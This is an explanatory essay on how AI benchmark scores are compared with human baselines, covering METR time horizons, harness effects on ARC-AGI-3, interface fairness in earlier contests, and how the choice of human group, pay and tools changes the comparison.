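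A task's length also depends on who does it. METR asked outside contractors to fix problems in its own software and compared them with the staff who maintained it. One repair took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes, so a model that can reliably make that repair can be credited with either a 5-minute or an 81-minute task. METR found that the contractors' times predicted the models' success better than the staff's times did. This makes sense because a model also starts without knowing the code.

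For these reasons, the time horizon is better for comparing AI models with one another than for determining when they overtake people. If METR overestimates or underestimates how long a set of tasks takes people, the error affects every model similarly, and METR has more confidence in the trend than in any one model's horizon. An employer who reads that a model has a two-hour horizon still needs to find out how long the model takes, what it costs, and whether the company's own staff would need two hours or ten minutes.

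## Checking the interface and the software around the model

METR had people and AI agents work on the same platform, but in most comparisons a person looks at a screen while the harness, the software around the model, sends the model text. The harness also controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. The interface and the harness can affect a score more than a calculator would, though few people would call them tools. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same 55 puzzle games.

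The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks.

### The games and their human baseline

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, describes 135 games, 25 of them public. Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid of colored cells, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The later levels of a game build on the earlier ones.

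Nearly 500 members of the public tried the games at a testing center in San Francisco. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They had one attempt at each game. They were prompted to finish after 20 minutes and had to stop after 30. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed.

When the ARC Prize Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it does not mean that a typical person can solve all of them. The foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the public games, which add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%.

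An AI system's score depends on how many actions it needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, it scores

(*h*/*a*)².

A system that takes 40 actions where the baseline is 20 scores 25% on that level. Later levels count for more, and beating the baseline earns a small, capped bonus. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but found that one lucky run could set the baseline.

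That median excludes people who got stuck, so 100% is a much higher standard than average human performance. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The forum post *momom2's shortform* calls the contrast between 100% for humans and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose a measure that would produce the result. This is a fair objection to the headline of March 2026, which compared the share of games that at least two people could complete with an AI score that penalizes every wasted move. But if a system later passes a strict baseline, the result is also more convincing.

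The score counts only actions in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model can therefore think for as long as it likes between moves without losing points. The score compares how much experience each side needs, but doesn't control for time or money. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, while the human testers cost roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

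### What the second harness adds

Each time a model has to move, the harness sends it a new request, and the model has access only to what that request contains. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same simple software for every company's models, and it carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long (OpenAI calls this compaction).

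OpenAI had argued for both features in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes one character, only about 42 grids fit. One level of a public game takes people about 50 actions, so a model that played equally well could lose the record of its first moves before finishing the level.

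Turning on both features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth of what it had been. OpenAI didn't publish a score with only one feature on, so we can't tell which mattered more.

ARC Prize then tested Astra with both harnesses on the 55 games of its semi-private set, which it keeps unpublished.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
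|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the Provider Adapter adds between 36 and 81 points. ARC Prize runs each test once, so the small differences within the right-hand column could be chance, but the gap between the columns is far too large to be chance. Extra computation doesn't explain the gap either, since where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were more than 3.5 times as fast.

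With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward. At low effort, more of that work is private and disappears after each move. This explanation would support OpenAI's diagnosis, but one run at each setting is weak evidence.

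OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with 99.9%. Many reports compare that figure with Sol's 7.8% on the semi-private games, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

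### Is memory part of the system?

ARC Prize calls the Standard harness an apples-to-apples comparison, meaning a comparison between models from different companies. That claim does not establish whether the harness puts a model on equal terms with people.

The human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, according to ARC Prize, but they did remember why they had made each move. The Standard harness gives the model a notepad but removes its memory of its own reasoning. The nearest human equivalent would be a relay in which a different stranger makes each move after reading the previous players' notes. A relay team would probably score well below 48%, and its score would be the proper baseline for Astra's 62.7%.

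OpenAI's strongest argument is that it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and deploys them that way in its products. An employer should therefore look at the Provider Adapter score, because the system would have those features on the job. A researcher who wants to know how well Astra learns new games also has reason to prefer that score, unless Astra's memory of its own reasoning is part of what she is testing.

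ARC Prize believes that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to cope with the Standard harness. This is reasonable, since anyone who understands a game should be able to write down what matters, and deciding what to keep is arguably part of learning. If the model writes the summary itself, compaction is similar to taking notes, but if separate software condenses the conversation, some of the credit belongs to that software. Outsiders also can't read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so they can't check what it carries forward.

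A harness can also contain its designers' insight into the games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness, built by researchers at Duke University, that let the model search its history with Python. The harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the score was 0% with or without it. The foundation concludes that scores obtained with a harness engineered for particular games are a poor measure of general ability.

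The same evidence suggests that testers can distinguish memory from outside engineering by checking whether the gain carries over to games the harness's designers never saw. The Provider Adapter passes this test, because OpenAI built its features for general use and they worked on nearly all of the unpublished games. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet drew a similar line when he replied to OpenAI in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" between companies but considered it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

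In terms of memory, the Provider Adapter is therefore the fairer of the two harnesses for comparing Astra with people. With it, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is good evidence that Astra learns such games in fewer moves than the typical person who completes them. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals that much of the real world lacks. The choice of harness also does not affect whether Astra had practiced on similar games in training, which *ARC-AGI-3* identifies as a risk for any model.

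The 62.7% score does not show that Astra beats the average tester, whose 48% is for the public games rather than the ones Astra played. ARC Prize describes the public games as easier in its technical paper but harder in its current testing policy. If the policy is right, the average tester would score more than 48% on the games Astra played, and might beat Astra.

#### Later claims, and harnesses with code

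Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% officially, reached 99.95% with the company's own harness. If this is right, the model contributed less to Astra's result than it seems. But the figure comes from the vendor, and its significance depends on which games the company used, because the foundation has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

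ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict patrols. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had nothing comparable. Memory is easier to justify as part of the system than a code interpreter, because the testers could use their own memories too.

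### Pictures for people, text for models

ARC Prize states that people and AI systems received identical information. The content was the same, but people saw a colored picture, while the models in OpenAI's July test received each grid as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that systems' performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends more on perception than on planning.

The foundation disagrees, citing the 97.1% that Opus 4.6 reached with the grid format unchanged. That result shows that a model can overcome the format in one game, but the format could still lower scores in others. If Astra also received text, its near-perfect scores are better evidence for the foundation's view, at least for Astra.

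For a claim about learning or reasoning, it is better to give people and models the format each reads most easily than to give both the same one. Showing the models pictures would not necessarily be fairer, since o3 solved most of Beger and colleagues' colored-grid puzzles from text but very few from images. People would probably struggle just as badly with 4,096 numbers.

### Earlier attempts at equal terms

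Contests held before language models had similar problems with speed and vision. In the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, contestants wait until the host has read a clue, and the first to press a buzzer may answer. IBM's Watson beat the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter in 2011. A light showed the two men when the buzzers were live, whereas Watson received an electronic signal and could respond in about eight milliseconds. At the show's request, IBM had given Watson a mechanical finger to press a real button, but this did not slow it enough to remove its advantage.

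The interface also put Watson at a disadvantage, because it couldn't hear its opponents and once repeated a wrong answer that Jennings had just given. On the last clue of each of the two games, all three contestants wrote down their answers and speed did not count. Both men answered both clues correctly, and Watson answered one. Two clues are too few to rank the contestants, but a long written round would have measured knowledge separately from buzzer speed.

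OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, and received the state of the game as data instead of watching a screen. Before a public match in August 2018, OpenAI slowed the system's reactions from 80 to 200 milliseconds, closer to human speed, and saw no sign that this changed how it played. The system won that match against a team made up largely of former professionals, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions. Fast reflexes were therefore probably not its main strength, although it still received information in a form that no human player had.

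AlphaStar's record in StarCraft II is harder to interpret. The version that lost used a camera view, but DeepMind had trained it that way for only about a week, so the camera may not have caused the loss. Later in 2019, DeepMind entered new versions on the game's public server with a camera view and a limit of 22 actions every five seconds, and they ranked above 99.8% of human players. This result is more modest than AlphaStar's earlier ten straight wins over professionals, but it is much better evidence of strategic skill because the action limit addressed the critics' main objection.

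The same kind of restriction thus had little effect in one contest but may have mattered in another. A tester who suspects that the interface favors one side has to change it and measure the result.

### How to check whether a score survives a change of harness

1. **Write down what each side has at every move.** This includes the format of the task, the controls, what the test-taker can remember or reread, and anything that software does on its behalf.
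2. **Keep everything else fixed.** Use the same version of the model, reasoning effort, questions, scoring and spending limit. ARC Prize publishes its testing code, so outsiders can do this for the public games.
3. **Run a minimal harness and the one the developer recommends.** If the scores differ, switch the features on one at a time. For Astra, this means four conditions: neither feature, retained reasoning only, compaction only, and both.
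4. **Include tasks that the harness's designers have never seen.** If the gain disappears on these, it came from the designers' knowledge of the test.
5. **Repeat each run.** A difference between harnesses means little if two runs with the same harness differ by as much.
6. **Read the records of tasks that only one harness solved.** A model that rediscovers the same rule every few moves has a memory problem. One that never discovers it has a different problem, which more memory is unlikely to fix.
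7. **Compare every score with the human baseline.** If the system is ahead with both harnesses, the crossing does not depend on this choice. If it is ahead with only one, the claim should name that harness, and the tester should check which one gives the system what the people had.

The main obstacle is cost, since each of Astra's runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000. A tester can save money by starting with a random sample of games. Twenty games would usually be enough to detect a 36-point gap, but a 3-point gap could be due to chance even with all 55.

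## Choosing the human group and its equipment

Even if an AI system scores about the same under every harness, it may outperform one group of people and do worse than another. The tester has to decide who takes the test, whether they work alone, what they may use, and how to pay and prepare them.

| Choice | Claim it suits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | The system outperforms the general public | On specialist questions, novices score near chance and almost any system wins |
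| Working professionals | The system could replace a worker | Testers recruit cheaper stand-ins, such as students |
| Best available experts | The system exceeds what people can do | Testers pick the top scorers afterwards, which rewards luck |
| One person | The system could do one person's job | A generalist gets questions that would normally go to a specialist |
| A team | The system could do work that people share | Testers pool several teams' successes, which gives people extra attempts |
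| No tools | The system has an ability that tools would replace | Readers mistake the score for people's normal level |
| Usual tools | The system could replace a worker | People get too little time to use the tools |
| AI assistance | The system no longer needs a person's help | The baseline changes with every new model |
| Pay for correct answers | The system outperforms people who are trying hard | The pay rewards something other than the reported score |
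| Practice with the format | The system has an underlying ability | The practice questions are too close to the real ones |

### Novices, professionals and experts

The choice of human group can change the date when AI passes the human baseline by a year or more. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests how well language models predict real events. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better.

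The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found that the best language models had passed the general public at forecasting but still trailed superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The top model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. The public's median forecast had been ahead of every language model a year earlier, but had since fallen to 22nd place. At the estimated rate of improvement, 0.016 a year, the models would need another 15 months to match superforecasters.

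The institute's later post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reports that the second gap has probably closed. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who notes that, with enough AI entries, one will beat the human score by chance. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer.

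Professionals are often too expensive to recruit. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had measured how much AI helps people with a task. One had studied legal work with law students because practicing lawyers' time cost too much. If students score lower than lawyers, an AI system will outscore the students first, and it will be premature to say that it outperforms lawyers. Safety researchers have a harder problem because they can't recruit real attackers. The people standing in for attackers may have the right skills but very different motives.

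### How recruitment and pay affect the average

People recruited online can produce very different baselines on the same questions. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, on the original ARC puzzles. These are predecessors of the ARC-AGI-3 games and use the same colored-grid format as Beger and colleagues' puzzles. Most participants received five puzzles, with three attempts at each and no time limit per puzzle. The results on the harder half of the 800 puzzles could support several different figures for "human performance".

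| Way of counting | Human score |
|---|---|
| Average, one attempt | 47.8% |
| Average, two attempts | 60.2% |
| Average, three attempts | 64.2% |
| Three attempts, with missing answers counted as failures | 55.9% |
| Three attempts, with missing answers counted as successes | 68.9% |
| Puzzles that at least one of about ten people solved | 98.8% |

The missing answers matter because 242 of the 946 people who received these puzzles did not finish. Some may have found the puzzles too hard, while others may have run out of time or had technical trouble. LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic, but the two are 13 points apart.

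Screening could matter just as much. About 17% of participants solved none of the puzzles they tried, and 34% solved all of them. If every participant had a 64.2% chance of solving each of five puzzles, only about 0.6% would solve none and 11% would solve all five. Part of the difference comes from people who quit after one or two puzzles, but participants probably also differed a lot in ability, effort or both.

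Attention checks that the tester chooses in advance are a better way to exclude careless participants than removing everyone who solved nothing, because the checks don't depend on the score. If all participants had attempted the same number of puzzles, removing those who solved nothing would raise the average from 64% to about 77%. That would be too high, since some of those people surely tried and failed.

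The pay gave participants little reason to persist. They earned $10, plus $1 if they had solved a puzzle chosen at random and described their solution adequately. A participant whose extra effort raised her chance of solving each puzzle by 20 percentage points could expect to earn about 20 cents more. LeGris and colleagues say that different pay, more time pressure or a broader group of people might have changed the average. They didn't vary the pay, so the size of its effect is unknown.

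In a smaller, earlier study from the same research group, people scored 83.8% on 40 of the 400 easier puzzles. The average on all 400 was 76.2%. An AI system that scored 80% on the easier puzzles would therefore be below the first human score but above the second.

Practice can also raise a human baseline. LeGris and colleagues gave participants a tutorial, a practice puzzle and a quiz on the instructions. Even so, the average rose by 12 points on the second attempt, after people had learned only that their first answer was wrong. Some of the first failures probably came from slips or misunderstandings rather than a lack of reasoning ability. Developers often refine an AI system's prompts and harness on sample questions before a test. If a comparison is meant to support a claim about ability, people should likewise practice on questions outside the test until their scores stop rising.

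### One person or a team

In practice, groups work on many hard problems, but the generalist physicians in Microsoft's diagnostic study worked alone. A tester who uses teams has to decide how to form them and how to combine their scores.

*How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest at MIT on 23 problems from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics. About forty specialists and exceptional undergraduates worked in eight teams of four or five for four and a half hours. The human baseline had tools, since teams could search the internet and write code, but they could not use generative AI or consult anyone outside the team.

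| Test-taker | Problems solved, out of 23 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | about 4.4 | 19% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini, medium effort | 5 | 22% |
| Best team | 6 | 26% |
| All eight teams pooled | 8 | 35% |

o4-mini beat the average team by less than one problem and lost to the best team by one. Epoch AI reasonably treats this as a rough tie. Much stronger models have appeared since, but the question of which human score to use remains.

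The average probably underestimates what a well-chosen team could do. The contest had advanced problems in four areas of mathematics, and none of the eight teams had specialists in all four. Pooling the teams' successes, as in Soohak, corrects for this but gives people eight attempts against o4-mini's one. Epoch AI concludes that the fair figure for this contest is between 20% and 30%.

The tester could narrow that range either by pooling eight runs of o4-mini and comparing them with the eight teams, or by putting a specialist from each area on one team and comparing that team with a single run. The second is better for a claim about replacing a research group, because an employer would assemble the group that way.

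The contest's points system may also have lowered the human scores. Teams competed for prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400. They earned two points for an advanced problem, one point for an easier problem, and an extra point for each area in which they solved at least one problem. A team that wanted to win might spend an hour on an advanced problem instead of finishing an easier one, but the published percentage counts both equally.

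#### Adjusting the human score for harder questions

Epoch AI also tried to estimate how people would do on the whole benchmark. The hardest tier made up 70% of the contest but only 40% of FrontierMath, so Epoch AI weighted the results to match the full set. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%.

The same adjustment gives o4-mini about 37%, but it scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch AI suspects that the contest's easier problems were unusually easy for their tier. If the adjustment inflated human scores by the same factor, people would score about 15% on average and 27% pooled.

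Whether o4-mini beats the average human team depends on which of the model's scores is used. It leads by 37% to 30% when both scores are adjusted, but trails by 11 percentage points when its measured score of 19% is compared with the adjusted human score. A tester should adjust both scores or neither, or better still, give people a random sample of the full benchmark.

#### Crowds that never meet

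A baseline can represent a group even if its members work separately. The superforecasters' score on ForecastBench comes from the median of many forecasts. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this is unfair to a single model, because a crowd's median forecast is usually more accurate than its members' individual forecasts.

The average of several forecasts never has a worse Brier score than the average of the individual scores, and the median usually has a similar advantage. For example, suppose two people give an event probabilities of 60% and 100%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0, which average 0.08, while the average of their forecasts, 80%, scores 0.04.

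Matching the superforecaster median is therefore harder than matching a typical superforecaster. The median is a suitable standard for an organization that would otherwise pay for a panel. For a claim about individual skill, the tester should compare one model with one person, or several models with several people.

### When people's usual tools include AI

The human baselines that allowed tools have so far mostly excluded AI, but many people now routinely use it. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Some of that increase may reflect more disclosure, but working without AI is becoming less typical for mathematicians.

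People who will work without AI are also becoming harder to find. METR found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they used AI tools in early 2025. It began a larger study that August, but METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR thinks this makes AI's benefit look too small, presumably because the people who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse.

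An unaided baseline has the same recruitment problem. The people who still agree to work without AI may be better at it than their colleagues, which would set the baseline too high. Or they may be less skilled or less up to date, which would set it too low.

Participants who agree not to use AI may still use it. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expects more cheating than in a drug trial, where people without the drug usually can't get it elsewhere. The interviewees suggest monitoring, restricted laptops, and an amnesty after the study in which participants can admit without penalty that they used AI.

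#### The same model on both sides

If testers let the human group use AI, they may end up comparing a model with people who are using that model. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) has seven tasks in which the test-taker builds an AI agent for a business, such as one that checks supplier invoices against contracts. The test-taker has to question a simulated business user to learn the detailed requirements.

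Two people attempted each task, with a target of four hours. They could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with the model Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers compared their work with that of Opus 4.8 on its own. Averaging the published scores over the seven tasks gives:

| Score used | Average |
|---|---|
| Weaker of the two human attempts | 49% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 54% |
| Mean of the two human attempts | 58% |
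| Stronger of the two human attempts | 66% |

Only two people did each task, so the result depends on which attempt counts. It also varies by task, with people leading 99% to 72% on the invoices and the model leading 70% to 54% on making slides.

Both sides used Opus 4.8, but the model worked alone in a harness the researchers had built, while the people had Claude Code. The 4-point difference therefore doesn't isolate what the people added. A newer model, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.1% in Claude Code and 44.7% in the researchers' harness, on a stricter measure that takes the lowest of three results for each test item. A harness effect of that size could easily account for the 4 points.

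The interviews with the business user provide better evidence of a human contribution. People obtained 83% of the requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 alone. An employer might conclude that it still needs a person to find out what the customer wants, even if a model writes most of the code.

#### Agents ranked among 29 teams

*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger comparison. In October 2025, 80 people in 29 teams competed for ten days on 17 data-science challenges, such as predicting insurance fraud or hospital readmissions. Teams could use any AI tools. The researchers then ran three AI agents on the same challenges without human help. The agents would have placed 9th, 10th and 11th.

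Ninth out of 29 sounds as if the best agent, MorphMind, beat most people who had AI. The scoring makes this less impressive. If *n* teams enter a challenge, the team in place *r* scores

(*n* + 1 − *r*)/*n*,

and a team that doesn't enter scores zero. The overall score averages the challenges within each industry, then averages the six industries. The best team scored 0.860, MorphMind 0.510 and the median team 0.156.

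A team that finished in the middle of every challenge it entered, but entered only a third of them, would score about 0.17. The median team may therefore have been competent but short of time. MorphMind attempted all 17 challenges and scored 0.510, so on average it finished near the middle of the teams that entered. Even GPT-4o, a model from 2024 that got one request per challenge, scored 0.183 and would have placed 14th.

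Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone. The best teams beat every agent, but the contest had no group without AI, so it can't show that the teams did better than people would have done alone. The agents also had only ten minutes per challenge, while a team had ten days and up to 100 submissions for each one. But the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after the contest, so they had a newer model than any of the teams.

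#### What an AI-assisted baseline measures

For an employer whose staff already use AI, the right baseline is people working with AI. The employer wants to know what it would lose by removing the person, and a score from people working without AI would not show that.

An assisted baseline is much less useful for deciding whether AI has overtaken people. If every participant submits the model's answer, the baseline equals the model's own score, however good or bad the model is. If the AI side has a newer model than the participants, as in AgentDS, some of its score may reflect only the difference between the two models. Assistance doesn't guarantee a high baseline either. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone.

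The baseline also goes out of date quickly. Each new model changes what assisted people can do, and people get better at using the models they have. Researchers can rerun an AI system overnight, but one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees points out that testing people with another model means recruiting a new group.

In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue that researchers should test people and AI together far more often, in what they call centaur evaluations. They believe that testing AI alone encourages developers to replace people, while testing joint work would encourage them to build systems that help people. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) makes a similar case and says the practical difficulties are real but can be overcome.

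The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, treats the result as a function of two inputs. If *K* is the model's budget in tokens or computing power and *L* is the number of minutes of human time, the performance of a team using model *i* is

*Y* = *f*ᵢ(*K*, *L*).

The page recommends reporting three values: people alone, *f*ᵢ(0, *L*); the model alone, *f*ᵢ(*K*, 0); and the two together, *f*ᵢ(*K*, *L*). It also recommends measuring how much each extra minute or token adds. *CentaurEval* (2025) applies the same three conditions to coding problems.

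When *K* is zero, the model contributes nothing, so the score for people alone should be the same whichever model is being studied. Of the three human and AI scores, only this one can be reused when a new model appears, provided that the people, the questions and the other tools stay the same. AppSci-Bench and AgentDS both lack this score. Joint testing is a good way to find out whether AI helps people, but testers still need a baseline without AI.

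### How fast AI passes through the human range

Equipment matters even more when someone uses human scores to estimate the speed of progress. In an invented example, people score between 30 and 70 points on a test without tools, and between 60 and 90 with their usual non-AI tools. A model scores 50 alone and 80 with tools.

When neither side has tools, the model scores exactly halfway up the human range. With tools, it outscores everyone in the unaided group by at least 10 points. When the people also have their tools, the tool-assisted model scores only two-thirds of the way up their range, and the best of them beat it by 10 points.

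The model itself didn't change. The tools raised its score by 30 points and the midpoint of the human range by 25, so it gained 5 points relative to people. A chart that showed the model at 50 one month and 80 the next, against the unaided human range, would make it look as if AI had gone from average to superhuman in a month.

To see the effect on a longer trend, suppose the model scores 0 without tools in year 0, gains 10 points a year, and always scores 30 points higher with tools. The model reaches the scores above in year 5.

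| What the chart compares | Reaches the bottom of the range | Reaches or passes the top | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without tools, people without tools | Year 3 | Year 7 | 4 years |
| Model with tools, people with tools | Year 3 | Year 6 | 3 years |
| Model with tools, people without tools | Year 0 | Year 4 | 4 years |
| Model gets tools in year 5, people without tools | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 years |

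If the model has tools throughout and the people never do, the model seems to overtake the best of them three years too early, but it still takes four years to pass through the human range. Giving the model tools partway through cuts this to two years. A reader who sees a sudden jump through the human range should therefore check whether the developer changed the equipment at that point.

The two even comparisons give different speeds, and both are valid. In this example, tools raise the weakest people's scores by 30 points and the strongest people's by 20, so the human range shrinks from 40 points to 30 and the model crosses it faster. Someone who reports that AI took three years to pass through the human range should say whether the people in that range had tools.

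The range between the lowest and highest human scores tends to widen as a tester recruits more people, so the same AI progress will seem slower against a larger group. Short tests also widen the range. In H-ARC, where most people had only five puzzles, individual scores ran from 0% to 100%. It is safer to use fixed percentiles, such as the 10th and 90th, as the ends of the range, and to give each person enough questions that luck has little effect on their score.

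The range of scores from people with AI assistance is a poor measure of how fast AI is progressing because it rises as the models improve. If the best assisted people always score 5 points higher than the latest model alone, the model will never reach the top of their range, even if it improves by 10 points every year.
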